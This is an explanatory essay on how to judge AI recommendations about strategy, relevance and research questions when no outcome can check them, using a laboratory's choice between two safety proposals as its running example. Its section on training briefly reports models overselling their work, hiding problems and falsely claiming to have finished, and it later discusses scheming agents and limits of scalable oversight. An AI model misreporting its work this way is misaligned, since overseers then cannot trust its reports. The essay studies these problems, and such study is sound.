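# Evaluating AI judgements of strategy, relevance and question choice when no external ground truth exists

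## What it means for a judgement to have no external ground truth

External ground truth is a fact or outcome, independent of the judges, that can be used to check whether a judgement is right. A forecast of rain on Tuesday has a ground truth, as does the claim that a number is prime. There seems to be none, or none that anyone can access, for many judgements that matter more, such as which research question to pursue, which strategy to adopt, or whether a piece of evidence bears on a decision. AI systems now make judgements of this kind, and developers use other AI systems to check them.

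Suppose the head of a laboratory has money for one of two AI safety proposals. Proposal A would test whether existing methods for detecting when a language model is lying keep working as models get larger. Proposal B is smaller and more speculative, and would have two researchers work out what would count as evidence that a model is hiding its aims. The head gives both proposals to an AI system, which recommends A and gives several pages of reasons that read well. She wants to know whether the recommendation is right, but it is hard to say what she should check it against.

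### How AI systems are trained and checked

Part of the difficulty comes from how an AI system learns to make recommendations. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, something scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The recommendations the model learns to make therefore depend heavily on what scores its attempts.

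Often the score comes from people, who compare two answers and pick the better one. Since no company can pay people to read millions of answers, developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices and use its predictions as the score. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. The system that recommended A has therefore learned, among other things, to write recommendations that look good to people. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. It attributes this behaviour to the way developers grade such work in training.

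The scorer can also be an AI judge, a language model that reads a piece of work, usually alongside a list of criteria, and returns a verdict. An AI judge is quick and cheap, but nothing guarantees that its verdict is right. Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), describes one use in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). One model stages a tempting scenario for the model under test, and a separate judge model scores how the tested model behaved. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best available measure of alignment.

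A formal verifier such as the proof checker Lean does carry a guarantee, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Ordinary software tests guarantee less, since they cover only what somebody thought to test, but they also run automatically and repeatedly, which *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) credits for much of the recent progress on coding and mathematics. Where a coded check is possible, it tends to be more accurate than an AI judge. *OpenComputer* (2026), a project that builds test environments for AI agents that operate desktop software, had human annotators judge 120 completed tasks, then scored the same runs with a coded verifier and with an AI judge working from screenshots. The verifier matched the human verdict on 113 tasks and the AI judge matched it on 95. A botched file can look about right on screen, which may explain some of the AI judge's failures.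 The human verdict is a reasonable yardstick for these tasks because a person can open the file and check it, but nobody can check proposal A that way.

Formal verification also leaves open whether a theorem was worth proving, a question much closer to the laboratory head's problem. Lean certifies only that the theorem follows from its premises. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) discusses AlphaProof Nexus, an AI system whose proofs Lean accepts with no gaps. When people had to read a proof to confirm it, they came to understand it along the way, but the new loop of generator, checker and training signal runs without a human reader.

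Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* states the pattern as a rule of thumb: the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If that is right, choosing between A and B is among the tasks with the poorest training signal.

Researchers proposed scalable oversight to address this gap. The term covers methods meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not evaluate unaided. Leike argued for scaling up human feedback as tasks get harder in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) returned to the case, arguing that paid raters could still mostly tell good answers from bad but eventually would not be able to. The hope is that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and that when a person judges with an AI assistant's help, judging the assistant is easier still, "and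 so on". An early trial at OpenAI gave mixed results. A model trained to point out bugs in code missed fewer of them than its predecessor, but when people used it to decide which programs were faulty, their improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Those programs at least had test cases to settle who was right. The problem known as the regress is whether a chain of checkers can supply a standard that none of them started with.

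### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The usual terms, "crisp" and "fuzzy", also come from Leike. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) restates the distinction: a crisp task has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer, while a fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether it has been done well. Proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. Tasks fall on a spectrum between the two, and crisp work often includes fuzzy work. For example, an engineer running a routine test of a model still has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an odd transcript.

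Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People readily recognise a picture of a bus, for example, even though they find it hard to state what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore distinguish hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is "systematically flawed". Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. It took Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 to overturn that belief.

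Wei lists "objective truth" among the things that make a task verifiable, and defines it as everyone agreeing on what good solutions are. By that definition, the existence of the aether would have counted as objective truth in 1880, because physicists broadly agreed on it. Agreement is often decent evidence of truth, but it is a fact about the judges, and a training process that rewards agreement will reward a shared mistake as readily as a correct answer.

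"Fuzzy" is also too broad a term. *Benchmarking Real Work* points out that a task can be hard to evaluate because the goal is unclear, or because the goal is clear but nobody can easily tell whether it was met. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. The difference matters in practice because more funding can help when the only obstacle to checking an answer is the cost.

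It also seems unsafe to let language models decide which rules a program can check and which need a judge. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested models on this task using 73 rules for a bank's credit agent. Every model tended to overstate what a program could check, and the models tended to be wrong on the same difficult cases. The rules all came from one deployed system and only 24 required judgement, so the direction of the error is better established than its size.

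Leike reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's scalable oversight research had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic had labels did not benefit much from reasoning. He also thought that alignment research could make a lot of progress without solving hard fuzzy tasks, because researchers spend only a small fraction of their time on decisions of taste. He may be right, but those decisions can determine what everyone works on the rest of the time.

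### Four ways for the truth to be missing

When people say that a judgement has no ground truth, they may mean any of four situations, which need different remedies.

In the first case, the truth exists but the judges cannot reach it. Leike frames supervision on hard tasks this way, writing that "the ground truth is out there somewhere" and that one builds proxies for it. For example, an AI agent's ten thousand actions either harmed somebody or didn't, even if no reviewer checks them all. Leike's suggestions for measuring progress rely on such a truth existing. One is to pay a better expert for better labels. Another is to plant a flaw in a piece of work and see whether the judge prefers the original, which yields a pair with a known answer even when nobody knows how good the original was.

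Sometimes the truth could be found, but only by risking unacceptable harm. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". Testing a drug on patients without laboratory tests first would give very direct information about its effects, but some patients could be harmed before the results were known. Similarly, the most direct test of whether a superintelligent system (one far beyond human ability) is safe would be to release it and observe what it does.

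In the second situation, the truth arrives too late to help with the decision. To borrow Wei's example, it takes a minute to propose that everyone should eat only bison and broccoli, and years to learn whether that does them good. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* sets out a common argument that research taste, the skill of choosing problems and designing studies, has the same problem, because even peer review often cannot tell how much an idea will matter, and this becomes clear only with time. Delay is the mildest of the four situations, since late answers can still be used to train future judges. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on research that finished after their training data ends, so that the answers exist but the systems have not seen them.

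The third situation is counterfactual. If the head funds A, B never runs. Y(A) is the value that would come from funding A, and Y(B) is the value that would come from funding B. Recommending A amounts to claiming that Y(A) is greater than Y(B), but she will observe at most one of the two, however long she waits. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986, and the standard way round it is to randomise over many cases and compare averages. A funder could do that by drawing lots among proposals of similar merit, as the Health Research Council of New Zealand has done for one of its grants. After enough draws, the funder would know something about how bold proposals compare with cautious ones in general, but it still would not know whether this particular A is better than this particular B.

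There may even be no fact about what B would have produced. Suppose its success depended on whether one of the two researchers happened to notice an odd result. On the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, it is then false that B would have succeeded and also false that it would have failed, because it might have done either. A judgement can still be right or wrong about the probability that B would have succeeded, but that probability is very hard to observe.

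The fourth situation differs in kind because no fact exists apart from somebody's purposes or considered judgement. In a talk on delegating open-ended thinking, Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, contrasted winning a game of Go with designing a great board game. For the second task, he said, "figuring out what it even means to do well is the key." Suppose the head knew everything about the futures of both proposals, including that A would certainly yield a dependable tool for today's models and that B had a one-in-ten chance of changing how the whole field thinks. She would still have to decide how much she cares about one against the other.

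Fixing a purpose shrinks this problem. If the laboratory's charter told her to maximise the number of deployed models that someone can reliably test for lying by 2030, the choice would become a difficult factual question of one of the first three kinds. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that clarifying an AI system's goal can move the human contribution from each run to the design stage. Someone still has to supply the goal, and someone has to be entitled to change it.

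### A forecast, a strategy, a relevance claim and a piece of advice

The conditions combine differently in different judgements. A forecast is the simplest case. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that a certain reactor will be supplying the grid by the end of 2030. The outcome will be known by then. The one complication is that a single event cannot refute "70 per cent", so her record has to include many forecasts before anyone can see whether things she rates at 70 per cent happen about seven times in ten. Purposes matter little beyond the choice of question and its wording. A conditional forecast is harder to check, because "If the head funds B, it will produce a usable definition within two years" never resolves if the head funds A instead.

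Strategy has all four problems at once. In September 1812, after the battle of Borodino, the Russian commander Kutuzov gave up Moscow to Napoleon without a second battle. He could not find out some of what he needed to know, such as the true condition of the French army. The consequences took weeks to appear. The second battle was never fought, so the French retreat that followed does not prove that fighting would have gone worse. Kutuzov also had to decide whether the city or the army mattered more, which no intelligence report could have settled. A company that cuts its prices to win a market is in much the same position. It can measure its revenue after the cut but not the revenue it would have had at the old price, and whether revenue was the right goal is for its owners to decide.

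A claim of relevance also depends on judgement, though it looks more factual. Bowkis and colleagues ask how relevant a given experiment is to whether the next AI agent is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The experiment uses a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave in order to study it. They use the question to show that breaking a large safety assessment into smaller tasks still leaves judgement calls within those tasks. In probability theory, a result is relevant to a hypothesis to the degree that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the ratio of the two likelihoods determines how much to change one's estimate. If the result would turn up in 60 per cent of scheming agents and 20 per cent of honest ones, the ratio is 3, and somebody who began at a 10 per cent chance of scheming should go to 25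 per cent. A colleague who thinks that artificial schemers have little in common with real ones might put the ratio at 1.1 and barely change their estimate.

If there were a large population of advanced agents, some scheming and some not, the ratio would be a fact about that population, though the data would be out of reach and perhaps unsafe to collect. No such population exists, so the numbers rest on each person's background picture of how these systems work. One picture may well be more accurate than the other, but it is less clear that a single correct ratio exists. Relevance to a decision also depends on purposes, because a result that could not change what the head does has no value of information for her, however much it teaches her about the hypothesis.

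Stuhlmüller's example of advice is whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. A patient can look up the complication rate, but she has to wait ten years to learn whether her own eyes will be dry and sore by then. She will never find out how the other choice would have turned out, and no ophthalmologist knows better than she does how much she minds glasses. Larger choices can be even harder to judge. The philosopher L. A. Paul points out in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that having a child, for instance, can change the preferences by which a person would assess the decision, so someone who is glad afterwards may be glad because her preferences have changed.

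The laboratory head's choice involves all of these kinds of question. Whether proposal A's statistical design can detect the effect under study is a factual question that a competent reviewer can probably settle. Either project's effect on the field would take years to appear, and the rejected project will leave no record. Proposal B is also harder to evaluate because it is conceptual work. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) observes that conceptual work is evaluated mainly by humans thinking about it, a method he considers comparatively weak. How to weigh a modest, likely gain against a large, unlikely one depends on what the laboratory is for.

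### What "systematically flawed" assumes

By definition, human judgement on a hard-to-supervise task is systematically flawed. In measurement, errors are systematic when they tend in the same direction, so that the differences between the verdicts and the true values do not average to zero over many cases. Without true values, these differences cannot be calculated.

Under the first three conditions, there is something for a judgement to be wrong about. Physicists who believed in the aether were wrong about whether it existed. Reviewers who overlook a planted bug are wrong about the bug, and investors who back charming founders too often are wrong about returns they will only learn of later. Even someone who habitually underrates speculative proposals may be wrong about what those proposals would have achieved. Since human judgement can fail in these ways, it makes sense to hope that an AI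 system might do better, or to fear that it has learned the same biases from its human raters.

The fourth condition does not obviously allow this. If the head, fully informed and in no hurry, prefers a dependable tool to a gamble on a new theory, it is not clear what she would be mistaken about. Most of the cases that worry Bowkis and colleagues are questions of fact, including the central one, whether the next agent is scheming. But they also list, among the important hard-to-supervise tasks, steering a body of research and judging which directions are worth pursuing. That is partly prediction and partly deciding what to want, and their definition applies less cleanly to the second part.

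Some criticisms of a judgement apply even when there is no true value to compare it with. If the head prefers proposal A to B, B to C, and C to A, something has gone wrong, whatever the proposals are worth. The same is true if she changes her mind when she sees the proposals in a different order, or if her choice works against one of her stated aims. A judge can detect such faults by comparing her verdicts with one another and with her aims. The comparison shows that she must give up at least one verdict, but not always which one.

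### Realism, Hume's critics and response-dependence

Philosophers have long disputed whether the fourth condition ever holds. Realists about value deny that it does. They hold that some things are more worth knowing than others whatever anybody thinks or wants, so the head who prefers A might simply be wrong, as she might be about the boiling point of a solvent. David Enoch defends a realism of this strength for ethics in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). For a realist, the fourth condition is really a case of the first, because the truth exists but is out of reach. Judgements of worth can then be systematically flawed, but no experiment or outcome would reveal the flaws. Sharon Street argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that natural selection shaped what people care about by favouring what helped their ancestors reproduce. If what is valuable doesn't depend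 on that history, it would be a remarkable coincidence for people to have come to value the right things. An AI system that learned to judge worth from human ratings has no obvious way of knowing the truth that people lack.

David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) looks for a standard of beauty that is not independent of people's judgements. Hume accepts that beauty depends on a response in the person who perceives it, but he denies that every response is as good as any other. He proposes as the standard the joint verdict of qualified critics, who have good sense, fine perception, practice, experience of comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. He illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at them. When the barrel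 is emptied, somebody finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom, which confirms both judgements.

In Hume's story, two men are mocked for tasting leather and iron in a wine, until the emptied barrel reveals a key on a leather thong. The key is external ground truth, because it shows that the tasters were right even to people who could not taste the leather or iron themselves. A poem offers no such proof, so Hume relies instead on general rules drawn from works that have pleased people everywhere, and on the test of time, as with Homer, whom readers in Paris and London still admired after two thousand years. Research sometimes does provide external ground truth. An idea that sounded odd may turn out to explain an experiment, and the people who saw its promise then gain credit for their judgement of the next idea, which has not yet been confirmed.

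Hume's critics have long objected that his account is circular, because good works are those that good critics like and good critics are those who like good works. Peter Kivy answered in 1967 that some of a good critic's qualifications can be recognised without settling any question of taste. Someone who knows nothing about wine can find out whether a taster has practised or is related to the vineyard's owner. Likewise, the head could choose reviewers who have run many projects, have seen some fail and have no stake in either proposal. She might usefully ask the same of an AI system. It has certainly read more proposals than any living reviewer, but it is less likely to be free of prejudice, because its training rewarded it for pleasing people.

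Hume also conceded that his critics will not always agree. He says a young man may prefer Ovid, a man of forty Horace and a man of fifty Tacitus, and none of them is at fault. So the critics' joint verdict ranks a masterpiece above hackwork but may leave two good books unranked. Similarly, ten qualified reviewers would probably all oppose a proposal with no control group, but they could split by temperament over A and B. If they did, the head could not use Hume's standard to choose between the two proposals.

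Later philosophers made the idea more exact and called it response-dependence, a term Mark Johnston introduced in 1989. They modelled it on colour. Roughly, a thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in normal light. Similarly, an option is good if and only if suitable judges, in suitable conditions, would approve of it. David Lewis offered a version in the same year, in which a thing is valuable if people who imagined it as fully as possible would want to want it.

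A realist can accept the "if and only if" but reverse the direction of explanation. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Crispin Wright's modern version asks whether the best judgements track a fact that was already there, as a good thermometer tracks temperature, or help to determine what the fact is. Wright also required a substantive description of the suitable circumstances, which matters for anyone who appeals to "considered judgement". If they are defined only as whatever circumstances would make the judge right, the formula holds of everything, including the boiling points of solvents, and we learn nothing about value from it.

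Under response-dependence, the truth about which proposal is better depends on judges, so it is not external, but the head can still get it wrong. With half of proposal B unread, she can be wrong about what she would conclude after a week with both. Human judgement can then be flawed compared with what the same person would conclude in better conditions, and an AI system might even predict her considered view more accurately than her first impression does. But that considered view is counterfactual, because she will not take the week. The answer also depends on which judges count as suitable. Her considered view may favour A while the field's favours B, and the formula does not specify whose should count. Some standards do rest on a decision. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that chains of calibration in metrology end at units whose values are fixed by definition. Everyone has accepted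 one definition of the metre, but there is no comparable agreement about which research is worth doing.

### Why a good outcome does not prove a good decision

A good outcome does not show that the judgement behind it was good. If the head funds A and it produces a celebrated result, people will still say that the AI system gave good advice. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied this kind of inference in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), a set of experiments with university students. In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. Students rated the quality of the physician's thinking higher when they read that the operation succeeded than when they read that the man died, although the physician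 knew the same things in both versions. Most of the students the experimenters asked about it agreed that the outcome should not count.

Other cases in the study involved gambles for money, in which the students could also learn how much the rejected option would have paid. They judged the decision more favourably when the rejected option turned out badly. In most real choices, including the laboratory head's, people never learn how the rejected option would have turned out, so they judge the decision only by the outcome of the chosen option.

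Baron and Hershey allowed that an evaluator who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably learn something from the outcome, since a surgeon whose patients keep surviving probably sees things that others miss. A single result is weak evidence, though. Suppose proposal A has a 30 per cent chance of a major finding and proposal B a 20 per cent chance, with findings of equal value. Choosing A is correct, but A will fail 70 per cent of the time. If the laboratory could run both, only B would succeed in 14 per cent of cases and only A in 24 per cent, so when the results differed they would favour the wrong proposal more than a third of the time. To tell a 30 per cent success rate from a 20 per cent one with the confidence that researchers usually ask for, the head would have to fund about 290 proposals of each kind.

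Reinforcement learning can use outcomes because luck averages out over thousands of attempts. This is why Griffin's first example of safe feedback is an AI system trained to increase the value of a pretend trading account. The account's value is available immediately, and a bad trade loses no real money. By contrast, a laboratory head makes perhaps a few dozen funding decisions in a career.

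## What makes a strategy or a question good

If we cannot tell from the outcome whether the laboratory head chose well, we can instead judge her choice by what she knew when she made it. Decision theory offers an exact way to do that. She lists the states the world might be in and gives each a probability. She then assigns a number, called a utility, to the result of each option in each state. An option's expected utility is the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that state. The best option is the one with the highest expected utility, whatever happens afterwards.

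### The value of an answer

Suppose the head gives a probability of 0.5 to the possibility that larger models will deceive their developers, which we can call the threat. Proposal A, the test of lie detection, is worth 10 to her if the threat is real and 0 if it isn't, because a lie detector is of no use on honest models. Proposal B, the attempt to say what would count as evidence that a model is hiding its aims, is worth 4 either way, because it would help to expose a deceptive model or clear an honest one. The expected utility of A is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and that of B is 4, so she should fund A.

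Now suppose she could first find out for certain whether the threat is real. She would fund A and get 10 if it is, or fund B and get 4 if it isn't. Before she hears the answer, that plan has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after an answer rather than before it. Here it is 7 − 5 = 2, so she should give up no more than 2 to have the question answered.

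The same calculation scores strategies, if a strategy is a plan for how to respond to what one learns. "Find out, then fund A if the threat is real and B if it isn't" scores 7, while "Fund A regardless" scores 5.

Small changes to her estimates change the value of the question a good deal:

| Her estimates | Deciding now | Deciding after a perfect answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
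| Threat 0.5, A worth 10 if it is real | 5 (fund A) | 7 | 2 |
| Threat 0.2, A worth 10 if it is real | 4 (fund B) | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Threat 0.5, A worth 5 if it is real | 4 (fund B) | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Threat 0.5, A worth 3 if it is real | 4 (fund B) | 4 | 0 |

In the last row, B is the better choice whether or not the threat is real. No answer could change what she does, so the question is worth nothing to her. When A's payoff is 10, the question is worth the most, 2.4, if she thinks the threat has a 0.4 probability of being real, because the two proposals are then tied.

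Real studies are sometimes wrong. One that gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time would be worth 1 to the head in the first row, but one that was right 60 per cent of the time would be worth nothing. After a "no" from the weaker study, she would still put the probability of the threat at 0.4. At that probability A and B both score 4, so although she would have learned something about the threat, she would have no reason to change her plan to fund A.

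The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for someone who reasons this way, a free answer never has a negative expected value. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out the proof and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of it in the 1920s. Once the head has the answer, she can pick the best option for that answer instead of one option to suit every possible answer, and on average that cannot be worse.

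The proof assumes that asking a question doesn't change the options or the facts. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed, and uses it up by lighting it to make sure it is dry. The assumption could also fail for the head, because B's two researchers may take other jobs while she waits for her answer.

Designers of AI agents have started to build the calculation into their systems. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an agent helping a user should estimate the value of each question it might ask, subtract the burden of asking it, and ask the one that scores highest. The agent acts once no question is worth the burden. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a question whose answer changes nothing may still be worth asking out of politeness or for the sake of the relationship.

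### Where the numbers come from

Two reviewers could agree about every payoff in the first row and differ only about the threat. If one puts the threat at 0.5 and the other at 0.2, the question is worth 2 to the first and 1.2 to the second. If a rival question is worth 1.5 to both, they will rank the two questions in opposite orders, even though both did the arithmetic correctly. They can't use past cases to settle the threat, because it concerns models that nobody has built. The payoffs are even harder to check, because 10 and 4 each combine a guess about what a proposal would achieve with a view of how much that achievement matters.

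The asker computes a question's value from her own beliefs, which creates a more awkward problem. If the head puts the probability of the threat at 0.02, the question is worth 0.12 to her, and if she is certain that there is no threat, it is worth nothing. She would calculate these values even if her beliefs were badly wrong. So the people who most need an answer may calculate the least value in seeking it. Good's proof does not help them, because the gain it guarantees is an expected gain, calculated from those same beliefs.

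The head may also refuse, with some justification, to name a single probability. If she can honestly say only that the probability of the threat is between 0.2 and 0.6, then A's expected utility is between 2 and 6, B's is still 4, and the calculation does not show which is better. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. Someone whose honest estimates are vague therefore has no general guarantee that even a free answer is worth having.

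The value of information also depends on which decisions are counted. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) follows the usual practice of defining that value relative to a given decision problem. As its title suggests, the same information can become more valuable when its owner has another decision to make. This definition works for a choice between A and B, but it makes basic research very hard to value. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how James Clerk Maxwell replaced separate laws about electricity and magnetism with a few equations, which turned out to imply waves that nobody had detected and that later made radio possible. To estimate the value of Maxwell's question, a funder in the 1860s would have had to include decisions about broadcasting. Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave decision theory its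 standard form, thought it ridiculous to plan a whole life this way and meant the theory for isolated problems small enough to set out in full.

The standard can still expose an incoherent set of estimates, and it often shows that answering a question people have argued over for weeks would not change what they do. But it only ranks questions according to beliefs and aims that somebody has to supply.

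### Relevance to a purpose

Relevance fits the same scheme. Evidence is relevant to a purpose if learning it could change what somebody should do to achieve that purpose. The same evidence can be much more relevant to one purpose than to another. In the mid-nineteenth century, the physician William Farr mapped cholera deaths across London and found that they clustered in low-lying districts. He thought that foul air settled there and caused the disease, but Asimov Press explains that these districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. Elevation was highly relevant to predicting where people would die next, but it drew the attention of anyone trying to prevent the deaths to the air and away from the water.

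Parts of a relevance claim can be tested. The next outbreak will show whether elevation predicts deaths. Once somebody has stated the payoffs, we can calculate whether a change of belief would change a decision, as in the table. Testers can also remove a document from the head's file to see whether the AI system's recommendation changes, or add an irrelevant one, such as a note about the typeface of proposal A. If the note changes the recommendation, the system has failed. Removing a genuine document is less conclusive, because a changed recommendation shows only that the document influenced it, not that it should have. None of these tests can settle whether London needed a forecast or a cure.

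### Wisdom

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, define wisdom as a set of strategies for handling intractable problems, which are those that analytic techniques cannot solve. Their list of such problems covers most of the cases where expected utility fails, including choices between values that share no common scale, decisions that change the preferences of the person deciding, outcomes nobody can list in full, and processes that change too much for anyone to learn their probabilities.

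On this account, people cope with such problems partly through rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case", and partly through stories about how events might unfold. Good rules can conflict. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust the people who know more" are both sound advice, and a wise person can tell which one applies. This requires a second layer of thinking that Johnson and colleagues call metacognition, which means monitoring and managing one's own thinking. They describe a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior doctor because she realises he knows the patient's history better.

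Johnson and colleagues suggest measuring wisdom in AI systems by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. The system would read a detailed dilemma and reflect on what to do next, and raters would score the reflection against criteria fixed beforehand. This would assess reasoning as well as outcomes. But, as with ratings in general, a rater can score only how humble a text sounds, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons.

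Some parts of wisdom have firmer tests. Testers can check whether a system knows the limits of its knowledge by comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right. They could also test for the cardiologist's deference by giving an AI system two versions of a case, one with a colleague who has read the patient's records and one with a colleague who has not, and seeing whether it defers only to the colleague who has read them.

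It is much harder to think of a test for another of the paper's examples, in which a mother persuades her children, who are fighting about money, to put their relationship first. She might be right, but some families would be better off settling the money dispute. The paper accepts an "intrinsic limit" on judging wisdom in advance. It lists as an open question how humans would know if an AI system became wiser than they are.

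### Judging a question and thinking of one

All these tests start with a question that somebody has already asked. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on AI systems that help improve themselves, treats generating research directions as a separate problem from evaluating them. Direction evaluation is judging whether a proposed line of research is sound and deserves resources. Direction generation is deciding which questions to consider, and noticing when a question that still scores well is no longer worth asking.

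Evaluating a strategy or question resembles checking, and researchers have begun to build benchmarks for it. Generating one, on this view, comes before any checking. The survey ranks the signals developers use to tell whether a system has improved, from proof checkers at the top to a model's own confidence at the bottom, but all of them apply to a question that has already been chosen.

One system in the survey illustrates the difference. It ran the later stages of a language model's training for several weeks with no human in the loop. Partway through, it detected that its internal score was reaching record highs while performance on an external leaderboard stayed flat, and it began to count such scores against a candidate. Few published systems have corrected themselves so impressively. Still, people had fixed the objective and what the system could try, and it could not find out whether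 the leaderboard was worth optimizing for.

Generating questions comes before evaluating them. That order doesn't by itself make generation difficult, but it matters because an evaluator cannot choose a question that isn't on the list. If the head ought to fund a proposal C that nobody has written, she won't learn that from even a flawless comparison of A with B.

The number of distinct ideas on the list therefore matters a good deal, and AI systems seem to produce few, even when several systems contribute. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 leading models the text of 102 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each one. They then estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contained. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model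 contained about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models contained only 3.6. For biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. The study compared models only with each other, so it doesn't show how varied the suggestions of ten scientists would have been, and its statistical measure of similarity between texts may miss differences that a specialist would think crucial.

### Frame lock-in

Generating good questions also requires noticing when the current one has gone stale. Chen and colleagues call the failure to do so frame lock-in. A system can be honest, varied in its output and well anchored in external evidence, yet keep optimising an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. Other failures show up in metrics the system already tracks. For example, a measure of variety will fall if outputs become repetitive. Frame lock-in can leave all of these metrics unchanged, because they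 measure progress on the old question.

Farr is a good human example. He kept careful records, and the correlation he found was real. More precise measurements of elevation would have improved his predictions but kept him focused on air as the cause. Asimov Press points out that an AI system trained on his records could have found subtler correlations of the same sort that would have helped predict which districts were at risk. Another physician, John Snow, argued that polluted water carried cholera, and Farr accepted this after the epidemic of 1866.

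The argument that AI systems could suffer from frame lock-in is stronger than the evidence that they do, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is scattered. In one study they cite, agents rediscovering laws in a simulated physical world reached the correct answer while defending a mechanism that their own data contradicted. In another, agents with access to records of earlier failed attempts made faster progress, but the records could also keep a capable agent from trying something quite different. The second result is closer to frame lock-in, but neither study observed a system persisting with a question that no longer mattered.

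The survey suggests measuring, for example, how much evidence a system needs before it drops an objective that a change in its environment has made obsolete. An experimenter can test this by deliberately making the objective obsolete. Outside the laboratory, where nobody arranges the change, people may disagree for years about whether it has happened.

### The McNamara fallacy

A question can also be the wrong one from the start. The McNamara fallacy is named after Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, whose department tracked progress by counting enemy dead. In the usual description, which goes back to the social researcher Daniel Yankelovich in 1972, people measure what is easy to measure and disregard the rest, then presume the rest is unimportant, and finally declare that it doesn't exist.

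Proposal B is conceptual work, so the head might be unable to put a figure on its benefits. She would commit the fallacy if she entered 0 where she had entered 4. A would then be at least as good as B whether or not the threat is real, so finding out could no longer change her choice. The value of the question would fall from 2 to 0, and she would have no reason to look into the threat.

Bisht and colleagues argue that AI pushes science in this direction because the tools need numerical targets and large, tidy datasets. Their running example is the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in batteries. A generative model can propose candidates that conduct ions well or have almost any other property a chemist specifies. But it does not determine whether the main obstacle is conductivity, the material's behaviour where it meets the electrode, or the difficulty of making it in volume,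 so a chemist has to judge that before using the model.

They also cite an analysis of 41.3 million research papers by Hao and colleagues. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, while AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent contraction in the range of topics studied. This narrowing is what we would expect from the fallacy, but it is modest. It is a loss only if some of the abandoned topics were worth keeping, and a count of topics cannot show whether they were.

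### Attempts to formalise interestingness

Scientists who pick good questions often say they follow what is interesting, so several researchers have tried to turn interest into a formula. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician, a program that combined simple concepts and kept the results that scored as interesting. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. But according to Asimov Press, many of its discoveries were already implicit in how Lenat had written mathematics into the program.

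*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) reviews the later proposals. One is to seek out whatever is rare, but in a large enough world nearly everything is rare. Another is to seek out whatever the system predicts badly. A system that follows this rule will keep watching television static, which is always unpredictable but contains nothing to learn. Better rules reward the system for what it learns, so it moves on from static and from anything it has mastered. Under these rules, however, the system can measure how much it has learned from something only after putting in the effort.

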